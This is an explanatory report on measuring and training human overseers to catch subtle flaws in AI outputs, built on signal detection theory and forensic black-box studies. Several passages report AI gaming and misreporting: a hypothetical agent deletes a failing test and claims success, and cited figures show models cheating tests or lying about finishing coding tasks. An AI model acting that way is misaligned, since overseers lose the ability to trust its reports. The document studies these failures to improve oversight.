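# Measuring and training human overseers' ability to catch subtle flaws in AI outputs

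## What overseers are asked to notice, and the case for training them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people check what an AI system produces or does and step in when something is wrong. These overseers, who may be raters, reviewers or auditors, judge whether an AI output is acceptable. The output may be a written answer, a piece of code, an image or a series of actions on a computer. Some flaws are obvious to anyone, but others are subtle enough that the output looks sound. Subtle flaws raise the questions of how often overseers miss them and whether training makes overseers better at catching them. Because experiments with AI outputs are recent, much of the evidence comes from older fields, especially fingerprint examination, and from research on perceptual skill and lie detection.

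Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns people to monitor a system, trains them for the role and gives them the means to intervene. In their account, whether overseers catch errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseers are to identify them, and what they can do afterwards. Training mainly improves overseers' ability to identify errors. It cannot help them find a flaw that leaves no trace, and it does little good if they have no power to intervene.

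### Where people's verdicts enter

Before releasing a model, developers show people its outputs and ask which they prefer, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the model towards the preferred kind. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, starts from these ratings. Because the model learns from the ratings, a rater's mistake affects more than one answer. If raters reliably prefer a confident wrong explanation to a hesitant right one, training produces more explanations that are confident and wrong.

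Once a model is in use, people review individual outputs before anyone acts on them. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a tool that examines CT scans of the head for bleeding, highlights suspect regions and attaches a probability. A radiologist makes a diagnosis using the scan and the tool's marks, and a senior radiologist may later audit the diagnoses. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of any system that the law classes as high-risk. The overseers are typically subject experts, such as doctors, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) also mentions specialists trained to detect AI failures.

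People also audit agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, for instance by writing and running code. An auditor searches the record of the agent's actions for anything suspicious. AISI expects automated filters to do most of the early sorting and a person to confirm any costly response to a filter's alarm. That person may be seeing the code for the first time.

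### What makes a flaw subtle

A subtle flaw is an error or deception in an output that looks sound on ordinary inspection. Suppose a model has to find the average speed of a van that drives 60 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour and returns at 60 kilometres an hour. The model adds the two speeds, halves the sum and answers 45. A reader who only rechecks the arithmetic will miss the error, because the arithmetic is correct. The mistake is giving the two speeds equal weight when the van spends two hours going out and only one coming back. It covers 120 kilometres in three hours, so its average speed is 40 kilometres an hour.

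Suppose a medical answer contains the sentence "The kidneys excrete paracetamol unchanged, so patients with severe liver disease can safely take the full dose." The sentence is fluent and specific but false, because the liver breaks down most of the drug. The wording gives no sign of the error, so the reader has to know this fact or look it up.

An agent's report can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a program that fails one of its automated tests. The agent deletes the test and reports that all tests now pass. Only someone who checks the record of changes would learn that the program is still broken.

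Real models do similar things. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite developers' own figures for two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

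They do not expect that to last. Training on human approval discourages only the mistakes that raters notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to look right. AI mistakes also need not resemble human ones. An agent testing whether another model is secretly scheming might name the test file "scheming_test.py", which would tip off that model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer has little reason to look for it. Agents also work so quickly that reviewers are under pressure to hurry. The point about training is the most worrying because it implies that flaws become subtler as raters improve, though this is an inference from incentives and not a measured trend.

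### Why human judgement may be the weak point

AISI's agenda lists several ways in which people can put systematic error into a training signal, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. Averaging over many raters would remove most random errors, but it doesn't remove a bias that the raters share, so the model learns it. The agenda also assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. For example, a judge may be unable to tell whether code will run just by reading it.

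Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026), extend the worry to every stage at which human judgement enters the making of an AI system, from the choice of training data to live supervision. (Alignment is the field's word for getting AI systems to behave as people want.) They name five bottlenecks:

- judgement that is biased and shifts with context
- values that differ between people and conflict
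- limited attention and throughput
- a limited ability to reason about what would have happened otherwise
- checks that demand more expertise than the overseer has

Training could plausibly reduce problems with bias, attention and expertise. It can help much less where people disagree about values, because there may be no correct verdict to train overseers towards.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) points out the irony that organisations often adopt an AI system because it should outdo human experts in some respect, then appoint those same experts to oversee it. The paper also cites cases in which human operators caught a machine's errors, so the irony does not prove that oversight fails. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, goes further, stating that as systems overtake people in many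 domains, those who give feedback can no longer evaluate whether outputs are correct, helpful or safe.

Very little of this is based on counts of overseers' errors. AISI's agenda is a list of open problems, and Voudouris and colleagues call the cognitive side of these judgements "strikingly under-examined". In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell had already warned that advanced systems might give answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are not obvious. They asked whether people are good enough as judges, and argued that only experiments could answer that question.

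### Keeping score

An experiment of this kind needs ground truth, which is the correct verdict on each item, known to the tester but not to the overseer being tested. The tester can then sort the overseer's answers. A hit is a flaw that the overseer flags, a miss is a flaw that the overseer accepts, and a false alarm is a sound output that the overseer flags. The base rate is the share of items that are flawed.

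Suppose an overseer reads 200 summaries, of which 10 contain a flaw, a base rate of 5 per cent. She flags 7 of the flawed summaries (hits), overlooks 3 (misses) and flags 19 sound ones (false alarms), so she is right about 178 of the 200, or 89 per cent. A colleague who approves everything is right about 190, or 95 per cent, but catches no flaws. Another who flags everything catches all 10 flaws but is just as useless, because her flags don't separate flawed summaries from sound ones. Ranking overseers by accuracy alone, or by hits alone, can therefore put them in the wrong order.

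### The precedent of forensic science

Fingerprint examiners worked for most of a century without any such score. An examiner compares a latent print, an often smudged, partial mark left at a crime scene, with a clear print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. The United States has no fixed rule for how much similarity is enough, so examiners rely on training and experience. Yet the FBI wrote in 1984 that fingerprinting alone had proved "both infallible and feasible". *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) quotes the line in its review for PCAST, the council of scientists and engineers that advised the US president. Judge Harry Edwards, who co-chaired an earlier review, recalls in PBS's *How Reliable Is Forensic Evidence in Court* that FBI experts told him and his colleagues the error rate was essentially zero. When a mistake came to light, defenders could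 blame the examiner and say that the method is always right when applied correctly.

That reply became less convincing after 2004, when an FBI examiner declared with "100 percent certainty" that a print from the Madrid train bombings belonged to Brandon Mayfield, an American in Oregon. The FBI arrested Mayfield, who had no connection with the attacks. The examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven points first marked in the latent print so that they agreed better with Mayfield's. According to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022), an FBI committee recommended in 2006 that the bureau test its examiners' accuracy directly, and the results of a large study followed in 2011.

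Between those dates, in 2009, the National Academy of Sciences published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*, a review that Edwards co-chaired. Its committee called claims of a zero error rate "not scientifically plausible". It also refused to separate the method from the people who use it, since the method consists largely of their judgements, and observed that a claim of perfection gives nobody a way to improve. In 2016, PCAST demanded that researchers test methods that depend on judgement by treating the examiner's head as a black box. Researchers should give many examiners many comparisons with known answers and count the errors, ignoring how the examiners reach their conclusions. PCAST said that experience, certification and agreement among practitioners cannot replace this test.

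Not all forensic practitioners accepted this. Kaminar, writing for an association of Texas prosecutors, recounts that the attorney general declined to adopt the recommendations, that crime laboratory directors objected to PCAST's methods, and that the FBI called its criteria "subjectively derived" and said PCAST had overlooked published studies that met them. In complaining about overlooked studies, however, the FBI accepted that studies of accuracy are the evidence that counts.

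Overseers of AI are now roughly where fingerprint examiners were before 2009, with few measured error rates and expertise that people take on trust. Kellman, Mnookin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* that as fingerprint databases grow, an automated search is more likely to turn up a close non-match, a print that looks very like the one from the crime scene but belongs to someone else. The search picks out, from millions of wrong prints, the ones most likely to fool an examiner. Training on human approval may similarly select the wrong answers most likely to fool an overseer. An overseer who accepts a flawed output makes the same kind of error as an examiner who declares a match between two such prints. Unlike fingerprints, however, a model's outputs can adapt to the people who judge them.

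### The argument for training overseers

The case for training runs through five premises, and a failure in any one of them weakens or breaks it:

1. Researchers can measure how often overseers err.
2. Flaws leave signs that a person can see or work out.
3. Practice makes people better at using those signs, and not merely more suspicious.
4. The improvement carries over to new models and new flaws.
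5. It survives working conditions, where flaws are rare and the machine is usually right.

Testing overseers requires outputs with a known ground truth, but nobody has one for many of the outputs that worry researchers most. AISI assumes that someone could in theory know an output's quality, even if it isn't immediately apparent. Bowkis and colleagues propose two stand-ins. One is a task that experts find easy to judge and novices find hard, so that an expert's verdict can serve as ground truth for testing novices. The other is a research problem that people solved only after the model's training data cutoff. Error rates measured on a stand-in apply to real work only to the extent that the two are alike, a condition PCAST also attached to forensic studies.

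Practice cannot change whether the flaws in an output leave signs that overseers can use. In the van problem the sign is in the working, while for the paracetamol sentence it lies outside the text. AISI notes that lay people can judge the trustworthiness of human experts partly from tone, confidence and crispness, and asks whether AI models give off similar signals. Bowkis and colleagues foresee the most advanced systems making arguments that no human can follow, in which case the premise that flaws leave usable signs would be false.

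The fingerprint evidence on practice is encouraging. Kellman and colleagues report that experts far outperform novices at matching prints, and attribute the skill to perceptual learning, the lasting improvement that comes with practice in telling similar things apart. The evidence for training overseers of automated systems is weaker, and *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes the benefits as inconsistent. A course that only makes people flag more items will raise both hits and false alarms, and a tester who counts only the hits will wrongly conclude that it worked. Psychologists therefore separate sensitivity, how well a person tells flawed items from sound ones, from response bias, how ready that person is to flag anything.

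Transfer, meaning improvement on items or tasks unlike those in the training, matters more for overseers than for fingerprint examiners because AI models change with each release. A sign that overseers learn to spot in one model may be gone from the next, perhaps because raters spotted it. Training could still be worthwhile without transfer, but someone would have to repeat it for every new model, with new examples of flaws that nobody has yet catalogued.

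Someone who does well in an hour-long test where half the items are flawed may do badly on the job, where almost all of them are fine. AISI raises this concern about auditors, who by default would have to stay alert for rare failures while reading records that are nearly all faultless. People who work for a long time with a machine that is usually right may also learn deference, the habit of accepting an answer because the machine gave it.

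Bowkis and colleagues grant that selecting and training judges can improve human judgement, but they expect it to fall short because they think human judgement is fundamentally limited. They put more hope in scalable oversight, which covers methods for judging work that is too hard to judge directly. Some break the work into smaller questions, and others have two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. All of them still need a person to give verdicts at some point. Irving and Askell suspect that debate between AI systems would work with judges above some threshold of ability and would amplify the judges' weaknesses below it. They offer this only as an intuition, but if it is right, a modest gain in skill could matter a great deal for judges just short of the threshold and hardly at all for those far below it.

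## Sensitivity and response bias

Researchers use signal detection theory to tell whether a course has raised overseers' sensitivity or only shifted their response bias. Statisticians and psychologists developed the theory in the early 1950s. Wixted (2026) argues in *Signal Detection Theory* that researchers can't avoid theory by using percentage correct instead, because that score also rests on assumptions about how people decide, which its users are usually unaware of.

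### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose an overseer reads an output and gets some amount of evidence that it is flawed. The amount varies because some sound outputs contain an odd phrase that looks suspicious, and some flawed ones look clean. If we plot the evidence from many sound outputs, we get a bell curve. The flawed outputs give a second bell curve, centred further to the right because they look more suspicious on average. The curves overlap, so even an overseer who never guesses will make mistakes.

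An overseer has to decide how much evidence of a flaw is enough to flag an output. This cut-off is her criterion. Her hit rate is the share of flawed outputs she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs she flags. If she lowers the criterion, both rates rise. To catch more flaws without raising more false alarms, she needs the distributions of evidence for flawed and sound outputs to be further apart.

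Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to work out the distance. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Then:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

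The hit rate determines how far the criterion lies from the centre of the flawed curve, and the false-alarm rate determines its distance from the centre of the sound curve. Together, these distances give d′. The bias measure, c, is the criterion's distance from the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means the overseer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means she is quick to flag them. The sign depends on which answer the researcher counts as a "yes". *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting the AI's advice as a "yes", so its negative c describes a trusting user.

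### The same hits from two courses

Suppose an overseer judges 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs, then takes one of two courses and judges 200 more.

| | Hits (of 100) | False alarms (of 100) | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.1 | 0.29 |
| After training A | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.1 | −0.29 |
| After training B | 80 | 20 | 80% | 1.7 | 0 |

Before training, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.20) is −0.84, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. Both courses raise her hits from 60 to 80, but training A does so only by moving her criterion. She catches 20 more flaws, rejects 20 more sound outputs and is still right 70 per cent of the time. Her manager could have got the same result without the training by telling her to flag whenever she was in doubt.

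If missing a flaw is much worse than wasting a check, a low criterion for flagging flaws is sensible, so response bias is not a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* models people who must decide whether to take an AI's advice, and finds that a neutral bias is best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. When the AI is more accurate, it is better to accept more of its advice. The best criterion also depends on how rare flaws are.

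Small tests make these estimates imprecise. With 100 items of each kind, the gain of about 0.6 in d′ under training B has a margin of error of roughly ±0.5, so a single overseer's gain is barely distinguishable from chance variation.

Rates of 0 or 100 per cent cause a different problem, because z is undefined for them. Wixted regards them as a sign that the test is too short or too easy, or that it pushes people into an extreme bias. For the few that remain, he recommends a correction of half an item, so that 25 hits out of 25 become 24.5. When flawed items are scarce, this correction can make an overseer who flags nothing appear able to detect flaws. The colleague in the earlier example approved all 200 summaries, 10 of them flawed. The correction turns her hit rate into 0.5 out of 10 and her false-alarm rate into 0.5 out of 190, which gives a d′ of about 1.1, as good as that of the untrained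 overseer in the table.

### The ROC curve and forced choice

An overseer's hit and false-alarm rates describe her performance at a single criterion. If she moved her criterion from very strict to very lax, the two rates would trace a curve called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. To estimate the curve, a tester asks her to rate each output, say from 1 (surely sound) to 6 (surely flawed), and computes both rates as if she had flagged everything rated 6, then everything rated 5 or more, and so on. Guessing gives a straight diagonal. The better she discriminates, the further the curve bows away from the diagonal, while changing her criterion only moves her along the curve.

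The area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen flawed output looks more suspicious to the overseer than a randomly chosen sound one. For two bell curves of equal width, it is the proportion of a standard bell curve lying below d′/√2. For the overseer in the table, the area is 0.78 before training, 0.78 after training A and 0.88 after training B.

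A tester can also measure that chance directly by showing the overseer one flawed and one sound output side by side and asking which is flawed. She picks whichever looks more suspicious, so she needs no criterion, and a general readiness to flag doesn't help her. She may still favour the output on the left, but shuffling the positions deals with that. Wixted considers percentage correct a perfectly good measure for this kind of test.

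Forced-choice tests measure which outputs a reviewer can tell apart, but they don't measure which ones she would flag at work, where she usually sees a single output and must accept or reject it. They also don't help when a rater compares two wrong answers, because she can prefer one without noticing a flaw in either.

### Applying the theory to AI oversight

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes studying human oversight in terms of sensitivity and response bias. The paper argues that oversight can reduce risk only if overseers reliably detect errors, which include both inaccurate and unfair outputs. Features of the task, the system and the person may affect sensitivity, response bias or both. Researchers could test, for instance, whether a time limit makes people worse at spotting errors or only changes how readily they report them. The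 paper offers a framework for experiments, not findings about how well overseers perform.

The distinction between sensitivity and response bias is useful because, as *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns, people can perform equally well with two kinds of AI decision aid but use different thresholds, and so make different errors. An aid that helps users weigh hypotheses leaves their threshold close to where it would be without AI.

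In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested AI overseers instead of people. Five language models checked restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements, and the overseers could always see the review that revealed the violation. The researchers varied the detail in the recommender's account of its own checks to see whether a rigorous-looking account would make the overseers less vigilant. Hits stayed above 99 per cent, but in the most susceptible model false alarms rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the account grew more detailed. Two frontier models barely changed. Because hit rates were so close to 100 per cent, the hit and false-alarm rates alone are a poor guide to whether sensitivity also fell. Human overseers may also react differently.

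The theory makes assumptions that overseers' work may not meet. One is that everything an overseer notices adds up on a single scale of suspicion. If she flags the answer about the van's average speed because the wording is clumsy, she scores a hit without having found the mistake. Asking overseers for their reasons helps to identify such hits. When Chen and colleagues did this, overseers correctly named the requirement that the recommendation had broken in 98 per cent of their hits.

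A person may also apply different criteria to different content. In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a tendency to accept whatever agrees with one's own views from both sensitivity to truth and an overall threshold. Suppose an overseer flags 60 per cent of flawed and 20 per cent of sound outputs when she likes their conclusions, but 80 and 40 per cent when she doesn't. If the two sets are equally large, a tester who pools them gets 70 and 30 per cent, which gives a c of 0. She then looks unbiased, although she is lenient with outputs whose conclusions she likes and harsh with the rest.

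The formula for d′ also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. The flawed curve could easily be wider, since some flaws are obvious and others almost invisible. Suppose it is one and a half times as wide as the sound curve, and its centre is 1.5 standard deviations of the sound curve further right. A lax overseer might then have 84 per cent hits and 50 per cent false alarms, for a d′ of 1.0. If she becomes stricter and changes nothing else, she might have 50 per cent hits and 7 per cent false alarms, which raises her d′ to 1.5 even though only her criterion has changed. Ratings and the area under the ROC curve avoid most of this problem, because they don't assume a particular shape for the curves.

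When the possible flaw is unfairness, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that there is a ground truth. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists every qualified applicant and nobody else, selecting 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The shortlist is fair if fairness means treating equally qualified people alike, but unfair if it means shortlisting the same share of each group. An overseer who flags the shortlist gets a hit or a false alarm depending on which standard the tester chose, so her d′ partly measures whether she agrees with the tester.

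Mistakes in the answer key also lower measured sensitivity. If a tenth of the items labelled flawed are actually sound, and a tenth of those labelled sound are actually flawed, a perfect overseer will appear to have 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms, so her measured d′ cannot exceed about 2.6.

### Games that teach people to spot fake news

Misinformation researchers have already argued over the question that training A raises. *Bad News* is a free online game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and learns six manipulation techniques, such as impersonating people and spreading conspiracy theories. The designers hope that a small dose of manipulation will protect players against real misinformation, much as a vaccine protects against disease. To test this, researchers asked people to rate the reliability of true and fake headlines before and after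 playing. Ratings of fake headlines fell, and ratings of true ones fell less or not at all, so the researchers concluded that players had become better at spotting misinformation.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ROC curve is bowed and a change of criterion alone can affect one rate much more than the other. Suppose a reader calls 50 per cent of fake headlines and 2 per cent of true ones false before the game, and 84 per cent of fakes and 16 per cent of true ones false after it. The rate rises by 34 points for fakes and only 14 for true headlines, but her d′ is about 2.0 both times, so her judgement hasn't improved.

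*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five published studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, using the area under the ROC curve. Discrimination improved by 0.17 standard deviations among players and by 0.09 among controls, who played *Tetris* or nothing, a difference well within chance. Readiness to call any headline false rose by 0.57 among players and 0.16 among controls, a gap that chance does not easily explain. The margin of error for the difference in discrimination is about 0.3 either way, so the data do not rule out a modest benefit.

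One of the five studies, with 13,564 players, did show a small gain in discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute it to the choice of headlines. The study's researchers had invented the fake headlines but taken the true ones from major news events. Players were already so sure these events had happened that a little extra suspicion could hardly change their judgments of the true headlines.

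They are less certain why players grew more suspicious. Players may have demanded more evidence before trusting a headline, or they may have kept the same standard but started to see manipulation everywhere, perhaps because respectable newspapers also use emotional and polarising language. Both explanations predict the same ratings. The difference matters for course design because telling players to relax their standard might fix the first problem, while the second requires teaching them better signs of manipulation.

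Supporters of inoculation replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without adding response bias. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford says this moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works, but he notes that all 33 experiments come from one extended research group. If their fake headlines share unrealistically clear signs of being fake, adding more experiments won't remove the flaw.

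By contrast, a separate meta-analysis, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found that inoculation and media-literacy training did not change discrimination but made people more willing to call things false. It covered 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Financial incentives improved discrimination, which suggests that some of the original errors came from lack of effort rather than lack of skill.

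Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, used average ratings rather than signal detection. Across 42 studies, inoculation lowered the credibility of false items and raised that of real ones. Suspicion alone would have lowered both, so the result is informative even without signal detection. However, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, observe that the effects on real news were largely negative in the studies covered by both Lu, Hu and colleagues' review and the 2023 reanalysis.

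Seabrooke and her colleagues also followed up the most impressive result for *Bad News*, a medium-sized gain in discrimination among 1,002 people in India. Everyone in that study saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may simply have been easier. The new experiment had 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for half of them. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after, and bias showed no clear overall change. Each test contained only two true headlines, so a participant's false-alarm rate at any cut-off could only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

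The evidence that *Bad News* improves discrimination is weak, and any gain is probably small. Researchers still disagree about whether inoculation in general improves it. The same disagreement could easily arise over a course for overseers if its developers test it on only a few sound outputs, or on sound outputs that are much easier to judge than the flawed ones.

### What a verdict is worth

A change of criterion also affects whoever relies on the overseer's verdicts. The strength of a flag as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. For the overseer in the table, this ratio is 3 before training, so a flag triples the odds that an output is flawed. It falls to 2 after training A and rises to 4 after training B. The likelihood ratio for an approval is the share of sound outputs she accepts divided by the share of flawed outputs she accepts. It is 2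 before training, 3 after training A and 4 after training B. Training A therefore makes her approvals more informative but her flags less so.

Thompson (2023) estimates how large this effect could be for fingerprints by fitting a signal detection model to the results of a large black-box study. Examiners can declare a match, exclude one or call the comparison inconclusive, so the model has two criteria, and inconclusive answers fall between them. In his fit, examiners declared a match when the similarity was at least 2.97 standard deviations above the average for prints from different people. The curve for prints from the same person was about one and a half times as wide as the curve for prints from different people, so the assumption of equal widths fails in this case.

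A reported match has a likelihood ratio of about 500 with the threshold at 2.97, about 250 at 2.75, and under 40 at 2.0. Lowering the threshold adds few true matches, because examiners already identify most of them, but it quickly multiplies the false matches, which are extremely rare at 2.97.

Thompson worries mainly that information with no bearing on the prints, such as news that the suspect has confessed, might lower the threshold. An examiner who hears of a confession may accept a weaker resemblance. She may even be right more often as a result, since people who confess are often guilty. But the court hears about the confession separately and treats the match as independent support, so it counts the confession twice. Thompson's figures come from a model, and he did not measure how far thresholds move in real cases. The direction of the effect is more secure, because it holds for any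 overlapping bell curves as long as the threshold lies in the overlap.

A reviewer who knows that an automated filter has already passed a piece of AI-written code may approve it on less evidence. Her approval then partly reflects the filter's result, so an organisation that treats the two as independent checks will be too confident in the code.

### Confidence is a separate measurement

People who rely on overseers often ask them how sure they are. An overseer's confidence can be accurate in two senses, both different from sensitivity. She is well calibrated if she is right about 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure. Her confidence is informative if it is higher when she is right than when she is wrong. Psychologists call this metacognitive sensitivity.

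Suppose two overseers each judge 200 outputs and get 60 of them wrong. One always says she is 70 per cent sure. Her calibration is perfect, but her confidence ratings don't help a reviewer decide which verdicts to recheck. The other says she is 95 per cent sure whenever she is right and 85 per cent sure whenever she is wrong. She is badly overconfident, but a reviewer can find every error by rechecking the verdicts marked 85. Real overseers will fall somewhere between these extremes, and a test must record confidence as well as verdicts to show where.

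Training can raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) reported that the game *Bad News* increased players' confidence as well as their resistance to fake news. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed the players' ratings from that experiment, they found that the area under the ROC curve had gone from 0.73 to 0.75, a change well within chance. Overseers who became more confident without getting better at the job might ask for a second opinion less often.

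Confidence tends to become more informative as sensitivity rises. In signal detection theory, people feel sure when the evidence lies far from their criterion, and their verdicts on such items are usually right. As the distributions of evidence for flawed and sound outputs move apart, more items fall far from the criterion. If trained overseers' confidence has become more informative, testers should therefore check whether d′ has also risen before concluding that the training taught overseers to recognize when they might be wrong.

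## Error rates: what studies of forensic examiners measured

The case for training overseers depends on being able to measure how often they err. Since 2011, researchers have tested several hundred practising forensic examiners on realistic items with known answers. They have also argued at length about what the scores mean, and anyone who tests overseers of AI will face the same problems of interpretation.

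### How a black-box study works

In a black-box study, researchers take prints from known fingers or fire bullets from known guns, so they know the source of each sample. They pair the samples, some from the same source and some from different sources, and send the pairs to examiners without the answers. For each pair, the examiner reports an identification (same source), an exclusion (different sources) or an inconclusive (no decision). Fingerprint examiners can also reject a smudged print as having "no value" before they see the print it is paired with. The researchers then check the examiners' conclusions against the known sources.

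In forensic science, a false positive is a wrong identification, where the examiner declares a match between samples from different sources, and a false negative is a wrong exclusion, where the examiner denies a real match. These terms are confusing when applied to overseers, who look for flaws rather than matches.

| Ground truth | Examiner declares a match, or overseer accepts | Examiner excludes, or overseer flags |
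|---|---|---|
| Different sources, or a flawed output | Wrong identification, or miss | Correct exclusion, or hit |
| Same source, or a sound output | Correct identification, or correct acceptance | Wrong exclusion, or false alarm |

Wrongly matching two similar prints is the same kind of error as accepting a flawed output, so a forensic examiner's false-positive rate corresponds to an overseer's miss rate, and the false-negative rate to the overseer's false-alarm rate.

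### The fingerprint study of 2011

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reports the study that the FBI's committee had requested after the Mayfield case. The bureau and its contractor Noblis tested 169 examiners with a median of ten years' experience. Each examiner judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 matched and 224 did not. To make the non-matching pairs hard, the researchers searched the FBI's database of 580 million fingers for lookalikes. Examiners had several weeks and were told to be as diligent as in casework, but they could not return to an earlier pair.

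The examiners made 6 wrong identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching pairs (0.1 per cent). Wrong exclusions were far more common, at 7.5 per cent of comparisons of matching pairs. About 85 per cent of the examiners made at least one wrong exclusion, although 65 per cent had said they were unaware of having made any since their training. Examiners rarely find out in casework that they have wrongly ruled someone out, so they had not learned their own error rate from years of practice.

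Examiners' years of experience did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. Certified examiners reached firm conclusions more often than uncertified ones, but they were not significantly more accurate. Both comparisons were among working professionals, so they don't contradict the finding that experts far outperform novices. They do suggest that an examiner's years of experience are a poor substitute for testing their accuracy.

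On five of the six pairs that led to wrong identifications, a large majority of the other examiners correctly excluded a match, and the examiner who made the mistake rated the comparison as difficult in only two cases. The surface the print was left on seems to have mattered more than the general difficulty of the pair. Four of the five latent prints involved came from galvanised metal, and the technique for making them visible had often turned parts of the ridges from dark to light. Prints from galvanised metal made up only 18 per cent of the non-matching latents. A study with more of them might have found a higher error rate among the same examiners, and a study with none might have found almost no wrong identifications. Similarly, the miss rate for a group of people overseeing AI outputs applies only to the mix of flaws they were tested on.

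### The same pairs seven months later

For *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), the same team retested 72 of the examiners after about seven months. Each judged 25 pairs without knowing that she had seen them before. The researchers wanted to measure repeatability (how often an examiner reaches the same decision twice) and compare it with reproducibility (how often two examiners agree).

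Examiners repeated 89 per cent of their identifications and 90 per cent of their exclusions. Most of the changed decisions became inconclusive, so examiners were mainly unsure whether a print contained enough information, and they seldom switched between identification and exclusion. They repeated 92 per cent of the identifications they had rated as medium difficulty or easier, and 69 per cent of those they had rated as difficult.

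Examiners saw four of the six wrongly identified pairs again and repeated none of the errors. Of 226 wrong exclusions, they repeated 68 (30 per cent), changed 97 to inconclusive and 47 to a correct identification, and judged the latent print to be of no value in the other 14. Examiners who make an error and avoid it months later probably don't lack the relevant knowledge. Their attention may have lapsed, or the pair may have been close to their threshold for a decision. Teaching new signs would do little for such errors, though it could help with the 30 per cent of wrong exclusions that persisted.

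### Newer studies and the people who make most of the errors

By 2022 the FBI's database had grown to 1.28 billion fingers, and Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022) warned that searches might now return closer lookalikes and lead to more errors. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) reported 14,224 responses from 156 examiners to pairs from searches of this database. Each examiner's set contained 80 non-matching and 20 matching pairs. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that participants were not told this split. Examiners made wrong identifications in 0.2 per cent of responses to non-matching pairs and wrong exclusions in 4.2 per cent of responses to matching pairs. The researchers found no evidence that the larger database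 had raised the rate of wrong identifications.

However, one participant made most of the wrong identifications. To and Cuellar count 11,394 responses to non-matching pairs, so 0.2 per cent is roughly 20 errors. The rate for the other 155 participants would be about half as high or lower, and that one participant's rate must have been around one in ten or worse.

Firearms examiners, who compare the marks a gun leaves on bullets and the cartridge cases it ejects, show a similar pattern. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, sent sets of bullets and cartridge cases to 173 examiners, who made 8,640 comparisons. They chose difficult material, including guns made one after another on the same production line and steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly. They estimated the rate of wrong identifications at 0.7 per cent for bullets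 and 0.9 per cent for cartridge cases, and the rate of wrong exclusions at 2.9 and 1.9 per cent respectively.

About 80 per cent of the examiners made no errors with bullets. Ten people made all 20 wrong identifications, and two of those ten made eight. One examiner received 18 non-matching bullet sets and matched 4 of them (22 per cent). Neither length of experience nor type of training was related to errors.

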